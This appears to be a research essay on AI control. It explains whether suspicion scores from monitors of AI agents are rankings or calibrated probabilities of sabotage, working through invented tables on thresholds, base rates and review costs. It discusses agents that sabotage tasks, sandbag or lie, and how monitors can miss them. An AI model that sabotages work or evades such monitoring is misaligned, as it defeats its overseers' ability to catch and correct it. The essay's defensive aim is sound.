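# Suspicion scores from AI monitors: rankings or calibrated probabilities of sabotage?

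## What is a suspicion score, and what could it mean?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own, calling tools to run commands, edit files or send email. The written record of its actions is called a transcript. A monitor is a model or classifier that reads the transcript, and sometimes the agent's reasoning, and judges whether something is wrong. It usually outputs a suspicion score, which is a number for one run (one attempt at one task) or for a single action within it. A higher score means the run or action is more suspicious.

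The worst thing a monitor might find is sabotage, in which an agent deliberately works against the task or the people it works for. In a benign run, the agent does only what the user asked. The monitor rates a run that scores 80 as more suspicious than one that scores 30, but it is unclear whether the 80 means anything by itself, for instance that eight in ten runs with that score are sabotage. This depends partly on where the score came from.

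### From a transcript to a number

The simplest way to get a suspicion score is to ask a language model for one. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) gave models the user's task and the transcript up to a given step, told them to think it through, and had them end with an integer from 0 to 100. A 0 means the model is certain that the agent has done nothing beyond the task, and a 100 means it is certain that the agent has done something the user did not ask for. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead asked its monitors for a probability between 0 and 1. In both cases the model writes the number as it writes any other text, and nothing in the procedure itself ensures that an 80 or a 0.8 matches a real-world frequency.

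A monitor's token probabilities give a finer score than the answer it prints. Before a language model writes anything, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on checking the reasoning of language models, uses these probabilities to score yes-or-no answers. It adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean yes to get Y, does the same for no to get N, and computes the score as Y / (Y + N). If the model puts 0.60 on the various spellings of yes, 0.20 on those of no and the rest on other words, the score is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. The printed verdict has only two possible values, so it leaves many runs tied. Ratings can be refined in the same way. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) averages all possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, so a model with 0.7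 on a rating of 2 and 0.3 on a rating of 5 produces a 2.9 where it would otherwise have printed a 2.

The 0.75 is the probability that the model writes yes. It describes the model's output, so it does not by itself mean there is a 75% chance of sabotage.

A trained classifier can produce a score without a written answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues built several classifiers called probes, which read the agent's activations, the internal numbers its network computes as it processes a transcript. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products, and uses a logistic function to convert the sum to a number between 0 and 1. They learned the weights from 163,016 transcripts labeled for whether the model states something it believes to be false. To score a step of an agent's work, they appended the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?"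 and ran the probe with each answer filled in. The score is the probe's output for "No." minus its output for "Yes."

Such a difference can be negative, so it is not a probability. Even without the subtraction, the score would be hard to interpret as a probability, because exactly half of the training transcripts contained a falsehood and the probe's probabilities reflect that rate. The probe also learned to detect falsehood, so using it to detect sabotage depends on the expectation that a saboteur will lie when questioned.

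Scores come on different scales. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025), which examines model judges in software engineering, reports that log-probability scores usually range from minus infinity to zero, while most judges that state a rating use a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10.

### Three readings of the same number

The weakest interpretation of a suspicion score is that it only ranks runs. If run A scores higher than run B, a reviewer with time for only one would read A. Any change that preserves the order, such as doubling all the scores or taking their logarithms, leaves their meaning the same.

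A benign percentile compares a run's score with the scores the monitor gave to a set of benign runs, the baseline set. A run at the 99th benign percentile scored higher than 99% of the baseline set. A threshold at that point (the score above which the monitor flags a run) should flag about 1% of benign runs in the same setting, meaning the same type of task, agent, monitor and monitor prompt. If people apply the threshold to runs that differ from the baseline set, there has been a shift, and the baseline no longer supports the 1% estimate.

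The most demanding way to read a suspicion score is as a calibrated probability, which means that for any value p, a share p of the runs scored p are sabotage. For example, three in ten runs scored 0.3 would be sabotage.

Software security already separates the last two readings. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each known software vulnerability a probability that someone will exploit it and a percentile that ranks it among other vulnerabilities. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, has written separate instructions for using the probability and the percentile in decisions. In another note on EPSS, CERT/CC points out that "the probability that" is incomplete until someone specifies the event, which applies equally to monitors.

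The wording of the prompt that Hollinsworth and colleagues used suggests that a suspicion score is the probability that the agent did something the user did not ask for, which is different from the probability that the run is sabotage. An agent that tidies a folder without being asked fits the prompt's description even if it means no harm. Even if a monitor's scores were perfectly calibrated for unrequested actions, reading them as probabilities of sabotage would therefore overstate that probability, perhaps by a lot. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not need calibrated probabilities for their own analysis, because they compared monitors by how well they ranked suspicious steps above innocent ones and set thresholds at the 99th percentile of the innocent steps' scores.

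### Ten transcripts

The table shows ten invented runs, two of which are sabotage. The first score is a monitor's stated rating, the second is that rating's percentile among benign runs in a separate baseline set, and the third is a probability of sabotage worked out by other means.

| Run | Truth | Stated rating (0–100) | Benign percentile | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | sabotage | 97 | 99 | 0.60 |
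| B | benign | 95 | 95 | 0.45 |
| C | benign | 92 | 84 | 0.30 |
| D | sabotage | 90 | 80 | 0.25 |
| E | benign | 85 | 70 | 0.15 |
| F | benign | 80 | 58 | 0.10 |
| G | benign | 70 | 45 | 0.06 |
| H | benign | 65 | 31 | 0.04 |
| I | benign | 55 | 19 | 0.03 |
| J | benign | 40 | 6 | 0.02 |

All three columns put the runs in the same order. Suppose an operator will accept one false alarm among the eight benign runs. A threshold of 93 on the rating, 90 on the percentile or 0.40 on the probability achieves this, and each flags only runs A and B. The choice of column makes no difference when the thresholds are matched this way, but it matters a lot if the operator applies the same round number to every column. For example, a threshold at the halfway mark flags nine runs by the rating, six by the percentile and one by the probability.

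With A and B flagged, we can calculate the usual measures by counting. The false-positive rate is the share of benign runs that the monitor flags, here 1 in 8, or 12.5%. The detection rate is the share of sabotage runs that it flags, here 1 in 2. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are sabotage, also 1 in 2 here. The base rate is the share of all runs that are sabotage, here 2 in 10, and doesn't depend on the monitor.

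To catch run D as well, the operator has to lower the threshold past C, which raises the detection rate to 100% and the false-positive rate to 25%. The ROC curve plots the two rates for every possible threshold, with the false-positive rate along the bottom and the detection rate up the side. Here it climbs to 50% at once (run A), stays level while the threshold passes B and C, then climbs to 100% at D and stays there. The area under the curve, the AUROC, is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.875. The AUROC is also the chance that a random sabotage run scores above a random benign run, with ties counting half. Run A scores above all eight benign runs and D above six of them, which makes 14 pairs out of 16, or 0.875.

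The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same for all three columns. It also includes performance at thresholds that nobody would use. In tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7% on one benchmark and the best text-reading monitor reached 97.7%. But at a 1% false-positive rate, on the agent where the gap was widest, a probe flagged more of the steps from the start of the hidden task onwards than a monitor built on the model Kimi K3 did, by 25 to 28 percentage points.

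The columns differ in calibration. If a column is calibrated, its values add up to the number of sabotage runs, apart from chance variation. There are two sabotage runs here. The probabilities add up to 2.0, while the ratings, read as percentages, add up to 7.7. If the ratings were true probabilities, there would be less than a one-in-a-thousand chance that the six lowest-scoring runs would all be benign.

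The percentiles add up to 5.9, which is too high for calibrated probabilities, and the excess follows from how percentiles are defined. Benign runs spread evenly over the benign percentiles, so they average about 0.5. With eight benign runs in ten, they alone contribute about 0.4 to the overall average, while a calibrated score would have to average 0.2, the base rate of sabotage. By the same arithmetic, a benign percentile cannot be a calibrated probability in any stream of runs where sabotage makes up less than a third.

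The last column could be calibrated, but ten runs are far too few to check whether three in ten runs scored 0.30 are sabotage. Calibration alone also wouldn't make the scores useful. A monitor that gave every run a 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated on these ten runs, but its AUROC would be 0.5, the same as random guessing. *Discrimination and Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), a guide for physicians in the journal *JAMA*, calls for both discrimination and calibration in a model that predicts illness. Discrimination means telling apart the patients who will have an event from those who will not, and calibration means getting their absolute risk right.

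The two properties also behave differently when sabotage becomes rarer. The likelihood ratio of a score or a flag is how many times more probable it is under sabotage than under benign work. For a flag at the threshold that catches A and B, the ratio is 50% / 12.5% = 4. Multiplying the odds of sabotage before the flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. In the table, the odds rise from 2 to 8 before the flag to even after it, which matches the precision of one half. If one run in a thousand were sabotage and the monitor were unchanged, the order, percentiles, false-positive rate and detection rate would stay the same, but the odds after a flag would drop to 4 to 999 and precision to 0.4%. Run A's score of 0.60 would have to fall to about 0.006 to remain calibrated.

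Real base rates can be lower still. After one of its models reached real systems during a test, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2%, for signs of internet access, and the company's own model Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents already on record and no others as severe. The scan was for internet access, not sabotage, but the same arithmetic applies to both. Even if each incident had spanned a hundred transcripts, fewer than one in 20,000 flagged transcripts would have belonged to an incident.

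### How likely and how bad

A high score may also reflect how harmful the suspected action would be, rather than how likely it is to be sabotage. CMS, the US agency that administers Medicare, gives the standard formula in its guidance on software vulnerabilities, which defines risk as likelihood times impact. Security teams have a separate score for each factor, EPSS for the likelihood of an attack and the older Common Vulnerability Scoring System for its severity.

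Scales for AI agents do not always separate the severity of harm from the grader's certainty. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades severity alone. Its levels run from no harmful effect, through reversible and then irreversible actions that affect only the user, to effects on other people, expanded access rights and finally a chain of escalating harmful acts. The 0–100 scale in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) combines severity and certainty: 50 stands for partial or milder harm, 75 for substantial harm with clear evidence, and 100 for harm that is complete, unambiguous and clearly evidenced. A score of 60 on that scale could therefore mean a small harm with clear evidence or a large harm with only partial evidence.

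It is easy to mistake a score for how deceptive an answer is for the probability that it is deceptive. In a separate test on politically sensitive questions, Hollinsworth and colleagues describe a judge's 0–100 score as a percentage confidence that an answer contains a falsehood, but the judge's instructions grade how deceptive the answer is, from mild softening to categorical denial. They kept only answers scoring above 90 or below 10, where the two readings mostly coincide, so this probably had little effect on the results. A monitor in daily use must also handle scores in the middle of the scale, where much of its work lies.

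Some scores deliberately combine likelihood and severity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability into one score between 1 and 64. Nobody can recover the factors from the product alone, and a frequent minor problem may get the same score as a rare disaster.

The table of ten runs shows why an operator might want probability and damage reported separately. Suppose the act the monitor suspects in run C would take one hour to undo, and the one in run J would take two hundred. With probabilities of 0.30 and 0.02, the expected loss is 0.3 hours for C and 4 hours for J, although J ranks last in all three columns. If the monitor had raised J's score to account for the damage, the run might have come to someone's attention, but the scores would no longer be probabilities of sabotage or rank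 the runs by how likely sabotage is.

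## When is the order of the scores enough?

A team that can review only a fixed number of runs needs scores that rank the most suspicious runs first. If the ranking is right, replacing the scores with calibrated probabilities doesn't change which runs the team reviews. This holds only under conditions that are easy to violate in practice.

### Changing the scores but keeping the order

Suppose someone replaces every suspicion score s with h(s), where h is strictly increasing, so a higher score always gets a higher new value. Passing raw scores through a logistic function to turn them into probabilities is one example.

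Because h preserves the order of the scores, an old score s is above a threshold t exactly when h(s) is above h(t). The threshold h(t) on the new scores therefore flags the same runs as t did on the old ones, with the same false-positive rate and detection rate. This holds for every t, so the ROC curve and the AUROC don't change. *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* (2018) extends the proof to the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the detection rate.

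When the scores change, the threshold has to change with them. Always flagging the top 2% of runs does this automatically, but a fixed cutoff of 0.5 will flag a different set of runs after the change. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) points out that the order of the scores alone does not determine precision or the detection rate, because both also depend on the decision rule. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (Gneiting and Walz, 2019) describes the ROC curve and the AUROC as measures of *potential* predictive ability, and says that other methods are needed to judge a score's actual value in a given application.

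The same proof shows that recalibration cannot improve the ranking of a bad monitor, because a strictly increasing change to the scores leaves the AUROC the same. When the AUROC is low, *proxymate* (2026), which covers how to diagnose unreliable proxy measures, recommends replacing the measure with a better one. For a monitor, that could mean using a different model or providing more information about the run.

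### The order that catches the most sabotage

The likelihood ratio gives the best possible order. For a transcript x, let p₁(x) be the probability that a sabotage run produces x and p₀(x) the probability that a benign run does. The likelihood ratio is

L(x) = p₁(x) / p₀(x).

A transcript can be very unusual and still have a low ratio. If an agent works in an obscure programming language, for example, its transcript will be rare among benign runs, but it may be just as rare among sabotage runs, which would make the ratio 1. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, make the same point about stars that appear close together in the sky. The low probability that chance would produce such a group is not, by itself, evidence of another cause.

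The Neyman-Pearson lemma implies that, among all monitoring rules with the same false-positive rate, none has a higher detection rate than the rule that flags every run whose likelihood ratio is above some cutoff k.

The proof compares the runs on which two rules disagree. Let W be the likelihood-ratio rule with threshold k, and let V be any other rule with the same false-positive rate. Since both rules flag the same share of benign runs, the transcripts that only W flags must contain the same share of benign runs as those that only V flags, say 0.5%. Suppose k is 20. Every transcript that only W flags is at least 20 times as probable under sabotage as under benign behavior, so these transcripts contain at least 20 × 0.5% = 10% of sabotage runs. Every transcript that only V flags has a ratio of at most 20, so those transcripts contain at most 10%. V therefore cannot catch more sabotage than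 W, and the same argument works for any other numbers.

Neyman and Pearson called such a rule a "rule of behaviour" and said that it limits how often its user is wrong in the long run, but does not show whether the hypothesis is true in a particular case. A review team uses a ranking in a similar way. It wants to find as much sabotage as possible over many weeks, and it can settle each case by reading the transcript.

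The lemma compares one kind of benign work with one kind of sabotage, but an agent might sabotage its work in many ways, such as planting a flaw in its code or quietly doing worse work than it can. The best order for catching one kind may be poor for catching another. Neyman and Pearson found that some problems have a single rule that is best against every alternative, and showed that in those cases even exact knowledge of how common each alternative is could not improve the test. In other problems no such rule exists, so the best order for a monitor depends on the mix of sabotage it will face.

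A calibrated probability p also depends on the base rate π, through the same multiplication of odds that applies to a flag (Bayes' rule):

p / (1 − p) = [π / (1 − π)] × L(x).

When all runs share one base rate, the bracket is the same for every run. A higher likelihood ratio then always means a higher probability, so sorting by either gives the same order. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2018), in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, state this more generally. For two classes, scoring by any strictly increasing function of the true probability minimises the chance of putting a random pair in the wrong order, which is equivalent to maximising the AUROC.

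Because a real monitor's score is neither the likelihood ratio nor the probability of sabotage, ranking runs by it gives the best order its scores allow only if the likelihood ratio rises with the score. Suppose a monitor gives 90 to any run that touches a password file, and most of those runs are harmless maintenance. If runs scored 80 are sabotage more often, an accurate conversion to probabilities would rank them above the runs scored 90, and the team would read different runs.

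The ROC curve can reveal such a fault. *A Bipartite Ranking Approach to the Two-Sample Problem* (2023) notes that if the likelihood ratio rises with the score, the curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right. A dent in the curve therefore suggests that a range of scores is in the wrong order, though with only a handful of sabotage runs the curve will be jagged by chance.

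### Twenty reviews for a thousand runs

Suppose a team has 1,000 runs from one setting and time to read 20. Ten of the runs are sabotage, though the team doesn't know this. The table groups these invented runs by the monitor's stated rating, from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Runs | Sabotage runs | Likelihood ratio | Share that are sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96–100 | 8 | 4 | 99 | 50% |
| 90–95 | 12 | 2 | 20 | 17% |
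| 70–89 | 80 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| 0–69 | 900 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.22% |

The likelihood ratio in the top row is the share of sabotage runs with that rating, 4 in 10, divided by the share of benign runs with it, 4 in 990.

Reviewers who read the 20 runs with the highest ratings find six of the ten sabotage runs. The ratings would be badly wrong as probabilities, since only one in six runs in the second row is sabotage. But if the team replaced every rating with the percentage in the last column, the top 20 runs would be the same, so the reviewers would still find six.

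If the base rate were lower, every percentage in the last column would be smaller, but the order would stay the same, as with the ten transcripts. The team would therefore still read the same 20 runs.

Calibration can even do slight harm in this example. Giving every run in a row the same probability creates ties, so the conversion is no longer strictly increasing. With 20 reviews this makes no difference, because the cut falls between two rows. With 15 reviews, the team would read the eight runs in the top row and then choose seven of the twelve tied runs below. Choosing at random would discard any information the original ratings held about those twelve. The team can easily avoid this by keeping the original ratings and using them to break ties.

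Reading runs in order of probability, highest first, finds the most sabotage on average, because the expected number of sabotage runs among those read is the sum of their probabilities. If the team has chosen a run with a probability of 10% and left out one with 20%, swapping them raises the expected number by 0.1. When no swap can raise it further, the team is reading the top 20. Researchers in document search call this the probability ranking principle. *Less is More* (Chen and Karger, 2017) describes it as provably optimal for fitting as many relevant documents as possible into a fixed number of results.

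*Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) shows how much can depend on whether a score is used as a ranking. It compares two classifiers, A and B. A ranked cases better, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.67 for B. But B had the better Brier score (the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better), at 0.24 against 0.33. The paper then calculates each classifier's average loss over a full range of relative weights for the two kinds of error.

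| How the threshold is set | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Score treated as a probability and compared with the relative cost | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Share of cases flagged matched to the relative cost | 0.188 | 0.248 |

B does better whenever the threshold is a score value. When the threshold is a share of cases to flag, only the order of the scores matters, and A has the lowest loss in the table. An operator who can flag a set share of cases would therefore give up the best option by rejecting A for its poor calibration.

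### Only the top of the list counts

If reviewers read only the 20 highest-scoring runs out of 1,000, the order of the other 980 doesn't affect what they find. AUROC depends on that order too, so it is a poor guide to the results of the review.

If a team reads only the 20 highest-scoring runs out of 1,000, ten of which are sabotage, a monitor with a high AUROC can still miss all ten. In an extreme case, 20 harmless runs score above all the sabotage runs, which in turn score above the other 970 harmless runs. Each sabotage run outranks 970 of the 990 harmless runs, so the AUROC is 0.98, but the team finds no sabotage. Another monitor might put six sabotage runs at the very top and the other four at the very bottom. Its AUROC is only 0.60, but the team finds six sabotage runs.

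Two less extreme monitors, P and Q, have these detection rates:

| False-positive rate | Detection rate of P | Detection rate of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 60% | 10% |
| 10% | 70% | 90% |
| 50% | 85% | 99% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

If straight lines connect the points, the AUROC is 0.83 for P and 0.92 for Q. The ROC curve for P rises almost vertically to a true-positive rate of 60% and then flattens. The curve for Q rises more slowly at first, crosses P's curve at a false-positive rate of about 7%, and stays above it from there. On the 1,000 runs, ten of which are sabotage, a team that could review 20 runs would find about six of the ten with P and about two with Q. A team that could review 150 runs would do better with Q.

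The part of the ROC curve between false-positive rates of 0% and 1% contributes at most 0.01 to a monitor's AUROC. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that if someone chose the share of cases to flag at random, with every share from 0% to 100% equally likely, the average loss would fall linearly as the AUROC rose. But a review team doesn't choose its workload at random. When it can read 2% of its runs, the detection rate at that workload is the number to compare, and real monitors with a high AUROC can have a low detection rate there.

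### When the order stops being enough

The argument so far assumes that all runs come from one setting. Suppose one type of task has a base rate of 1 in 10 and another has 1 in 1,000. A run of the first type with a likelihood ratio of 5 has a 36% chance of being sabotaged, while a run of the second type with a ratio of 50 has only a 5% chance. Sorting by likelihood ratio would wrongly rank the second run above the first. Scores can also be higher in one setting than in another. *When, Not How Much* (2026), on forecasts of rare events, notes that a pooled ranking may change when each group's scores undergo a different order-preserving transformation.

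To sort runs, the team also needs a single score for each run, but many monitors score individual steps. If the team averages the step scores, the ranking of runs depends on more than the order of those scores. Suppose run A has two steps scored 0.9 and 0.1, and run B has two steps each scored 0.6. B ranks first, with an average of 0.6 against 0.5. Squaring every step score keeps the steps in the same order, but the averages become 0.41 for A and 0.36 for B, so A now ranks first. Averaging the scores of two monitors can cause the same problem. Using each run's highest step score avoids it, because the highest step stays the highest after any order-preserving change.

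The argument also fails when the stakes are unequal. Neyman and Pearson assumed that all false alarms are equally bad, writing of a false alarm that "it does not matter on which sample we make it". But sabotage runs may differ greatly in the damage they do, and a team that wants to prevent the most damage should sort by probability times damage. Suppose run X has a score of 0.4 and would take one hour to repair, and run Y has a score of 0.2 and would take three. The products are 0.4 and 0.6, so Y comes first. Squaring the scores keeps their ranking but changes the products to 0.16 and 0.12, so X comes first. At most one of these orders can be based on the true probabilities, and we can't tell which from the ranking of the scores alone.

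The value of a review may also depend on which other runs the team reads. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, identified this as the main weakness of ranking by probability, which judges each document separately. Suppose runs A and B are copies of the same behaviour, so either both are sabotage or neither is, and the probability that both are is 50%. An unrelated run C has a probability of 30%. If the team can review two runs, reading A and B finds one sabotage run on average, and reading A and C finds 0.8. But the chance of finding at least one is 50% for A and B and 65% for A and C. If a single confirmed case is enough to stop the agent and start an investigation, the team should read C instead of B, even though B ranks higher. Chen and Karger likewise found that ranking by probability can be suboptimal for searchers who need only a limited number of relevant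 documents.

Finally, the order is enough only if the number of reviews is fixed in advance. A ranking of 1,000 runs always has a top 20, even if every run is benign, and the team can't tell from the order whether to stop after five or continue to fifty. *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction* (2007) makes a similar distinction in medicine between diagnostic testing, where the AUROC became popular, and the prediction of future risk, where calibration matters too. Calibration also matters to a review team that has to decide whether the next run is worth an hour of someone's time.

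## Which decisions need a calibrated probability?

Whether to read one more transcript depends on how likely the run is to be sabotage and how much damage a missed case would do.

### When is a flag worth its cost?

Let p be the probability that a run is sabotage. Flagging a benign run costs c, mostly in reviewers' time, and failing to flag a sabotage run loses L. (L here is an amount of money and has nothing to do with the likelihood ratio L(x).) If the operator flags the run, the expected cost is (1 − p)c, since the false alarm costs something only when the run is benign. If the operator lets the run go, the expected cost is pL. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p)c < pL, which rearranges to

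p > c / (c + L).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version with a separate cost for each combination of verdict and truth. Only the ratio of c to L matters, so doubling both does not change the decision.

Reading a transcript takes as long when the run is sabotage as when it is benign. The cost of review can still be charged only to benign runs if L is the cost of missing sabotage minus the cost of catching it. If a review costs $100 and prevents damage of D, then L = D − $100 and the cut is $100/D. Elkan warns about errors in this kind of bookkeeping. In a well-known dataset of loan applications, the cost table lists a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although a refusal leaves the bank with the same money either way.

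Suppose c is $100 and L is $1,000,000. The cut is then 100/1,000,100, or about 1 in 10,000. A run with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sabotage has an expected loss of $1,000 and is worth reading, but a run with a 1 in 100,000 chance has an expected loss of $10 and isn't. The two probabilities differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a monitor that answers in whole percentages would round both to 0.

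Whether a run's probability is 60% or 90% makes no difference to this decision, because both are far above the cut. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models*, which deals with predictions of illness, likewise finds that miscalibration matters most for risks close to the treatment threshold. A monitor that is accurate on average, or for its highest scores, may still be useless for deciding which runs to read if it is inaccurate for probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

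### How many flags are real?

Suppose a monitor has a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and one run in 10,000 is sabotage. In a million runs, the expected counts are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,079 | 989,921 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 80/10,079, or 0.8%. In general, with base rate π, detection rate d and false-positive rate f,

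precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Raising the detection rate barely improves precision, which would still be just under 1% even if the monitor caught all 100 sabotage runs. For half the flags to be real sabotage, the false-positive rate would have to fall by a factor of 125, to about 0.008%.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, did this calculation for computer networks. He imagined a site with a few dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. A detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, counting each block of ten records as one event, the site's only security officer would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Several of the published detectors he compared had false-positive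 rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than he required, though the best came close.

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives a similar example about people. In it, 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, take a lie detector test that is assumed to be more accurate than the evidence supports. If the examiners set the threshold to catch 80% of the spies, eight spies and 1,598 loyal employees fail. With a much higher threshold, only 39 loyal employees fail, but eight of the ten spies pass. Both thresholds use the same ranking. Moving from the higher threshold to the lower one catches six more spies but adds 1,559 false alarms, or about 260 per additional spy, so it is worthwhile only if missing a spy is at least about 260 times as bad as wrongly suspecting a loyal employee.

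Flags can be useful even when their precision is low. In the table above, precision is 0.8%, about 80 times the cut of 1 in 10,000. Reading all 10,079 flagged transcripts would cost about $1 million and prevent 80 losses of $1 million each. This assumes that reviewers read the last transcript as carefully as the first, despite about 125 false alarms for every real case. Axelsson doubted that they would. He found no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested to him that most people lose faith in an alarm long before its precision drops to 1%. If tired reviewers start approving flagged runs without reading them carefully, they will catch fewer than 80 of the sabotage runs.

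### Runs with different stakes

The cut depends on L, so runs that could do different amounts of damage need different cuts. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card payment of x dollars. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in customer annoyance. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full x, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of x. The bank should therefore refuse when the probability of fraud exceeds

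(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x).

The bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2%. If a payment has a 5% chance of being fraudulent, the bank should therefore approve it at $100 and refuse it at $10,000, even though the larger payment is also most likely legitimate.

The same happens with agents. Suppose one agent edits documentation, where sabotage would cost $2,000, and its run has a 1% chance of being sabotage. Another agent changes payment software, where sabotage would cost $1,000,000, and its run has a 0.1% chance. The expected losses are $20 and $1,000. If a review costs $100, only the second run is worth reviewing, even though a ranking by suspicion would put it below the first.

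Now suppose the monitor overstates both probabilities tenfold. The payment run still ranks first by expected loss, because multiplying both losses by ten doesn't change their order. But the documentation run's expected loss now appears to be $200 instead of $20, so the operator spends $100 on a review that isn't worth it. The operator can therefore rank runs by expected loss even if the probabilities are all wrong by the same factor, but needs the actual probability to decide whether a review is worth its price.

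Someone also has to estimate the loss, L. *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (Elkan, 2001) notes, in announcing follow-up work, that both the costs and the probabilities are unknown for new cases. When the probability p is small, a tenfold error in L distorts the decision as much as a tenfold error in p. An operator who can only guess whether a compromised payment system would cost $100,000 or $10 million therefore gains little from knowing p to the second decimal place.

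### A closer look, a pause or an accusation

The possible responses to a flag differ widely in cost. The invented figures below are for a run where undetected sabotage would cost $1,000,000.

| Response | Cost of the response | Share of the loss it prevents | Cheapest when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | 0% | below 0.0125% |
| Read the transcript | $100 | 80% | 0.0125% to 6.6% |
| Pause the agent | $10,000 | 95% | 6.6% to 80% |
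| Declare the agent a saboteur and withdraw it | $50,000 | 100% | above 80% |

Each boundary is the probability of sabotage, p, at which two neighbouring responses have the same expected cost. Reading costs $100 plus the 20% of the loss it fails to prevent, for an expected cost of $100 + $200,000p. Pausing has an expected cost of $10,000 + $50,000p. The two are equal when p is 6.6%.

The top run in a ranking could belong in any of these rows. A flagged run from the earlier example, with a 0.8% probability of sabotage, is worth reading, but pausing the agent on the flag alone would be a mistake. If the reviewer then finds evidence in the transcript with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the probability rises to about 89%, which is enough for the most drastic response.

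The National Research Council recommended a similar sequence for polygraph screening of employees. If agencies use it at all, a failed test should trigger a detailed investigation and never be the sole basis for a personnel decision. The council added that doctors can use imprecise screening tests because they often have a more accurate test to follow up with, but that no such test existed for the polygraph. Reviewers of AI agents probably have better follow-up checks, since they can inspect the files an agent changed and rerun its code, although they may still miss a well-hidden flaw.

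In medicine, a flag can justify attention but not drastic action. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) tested a model that predicts deaths in neurological intensive care. Nearly 70% of the patients it classified as high-risk survived to discharge, and the study warns against using its threshold to limit anyone's treatment. The model's precision of about 30% would still be excellent for deciding whose chart to check first.

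### How many reviewers, and how much sabotage?

Unlike a team with a fixed number of reviews, an operator who has to choose that number needs to know where the probability falls below the cut. Take the earlier example of 1,000 runs, in which the share of sabotage was 50% among the top 8 runs, 17% among the next 12, 2.5% among the next 80 and 0.22% among the remaining 900. If a review costs $100, the number of runs worth reading depends on the loss:

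| Loss from a missed case | Cut | Runs worth reading |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 9.1% | 20 |
| $10,000 | 1.0% | 100 |
| $100,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

If each reviewer reads 20 transcripts a day, the operator needs one, five or fifty reviewers to read these runs in a day, though the ranking is the same in every row. An operator who mistook the monitor's ratings for probabilities would hire too many people. If each missed case costs $1,000, the 80 runs rated 70 to 89 would seem far above the cutoff, but reading them would cost $8,000 and prevent only $2,000 of damage.

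The numbers are much larger at a big developer. IT Brief UK, a trade publication, reports that OpenAI's monitor read tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. A false-positive rate of 1% would have produced hundreds of thousands of flags, and reviewing them would have taken far more staff.

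The monitor could have missed some serious misbehaviour, so the lack of top-level alerts doesn't establish how much there was. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. This is some evidence of a good detection rate, but employees are most likely to report behaviour that is easy to notice.

To estimate the total amount of sabotage, an operator can work backwards from the share of runs flagged, q. Since q = πd + (1 − π)f, the base rate is

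π = (q − f) / (d − f).

In the million-run example, q is 1.0079%, and the formula correctly gives 1 in 10,000. But the answer is very sensitive to f, the false-positive rate. An operator who believed f was 0.99% instead of 1% would estimate 227 sabotage runs when there are 100, and one who believed it was 1.01% would get a negative number.

Another way to estimate the total is to add up calibrated probabilities over all the runs, as with the ten transcripts. The lowest scores matter most because there are so many of them. The 989,921 unflagged runs in the example contain 20 cases of sabotage, or about 2 per 100,000. If the monitor never gave a probability below 0.1%, the probabilities for these runs alone would add up to 990 or more. That error would make the estimated total far too high, though it would hardly affect a decision to pause an agent.

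### Four models with the same ranking

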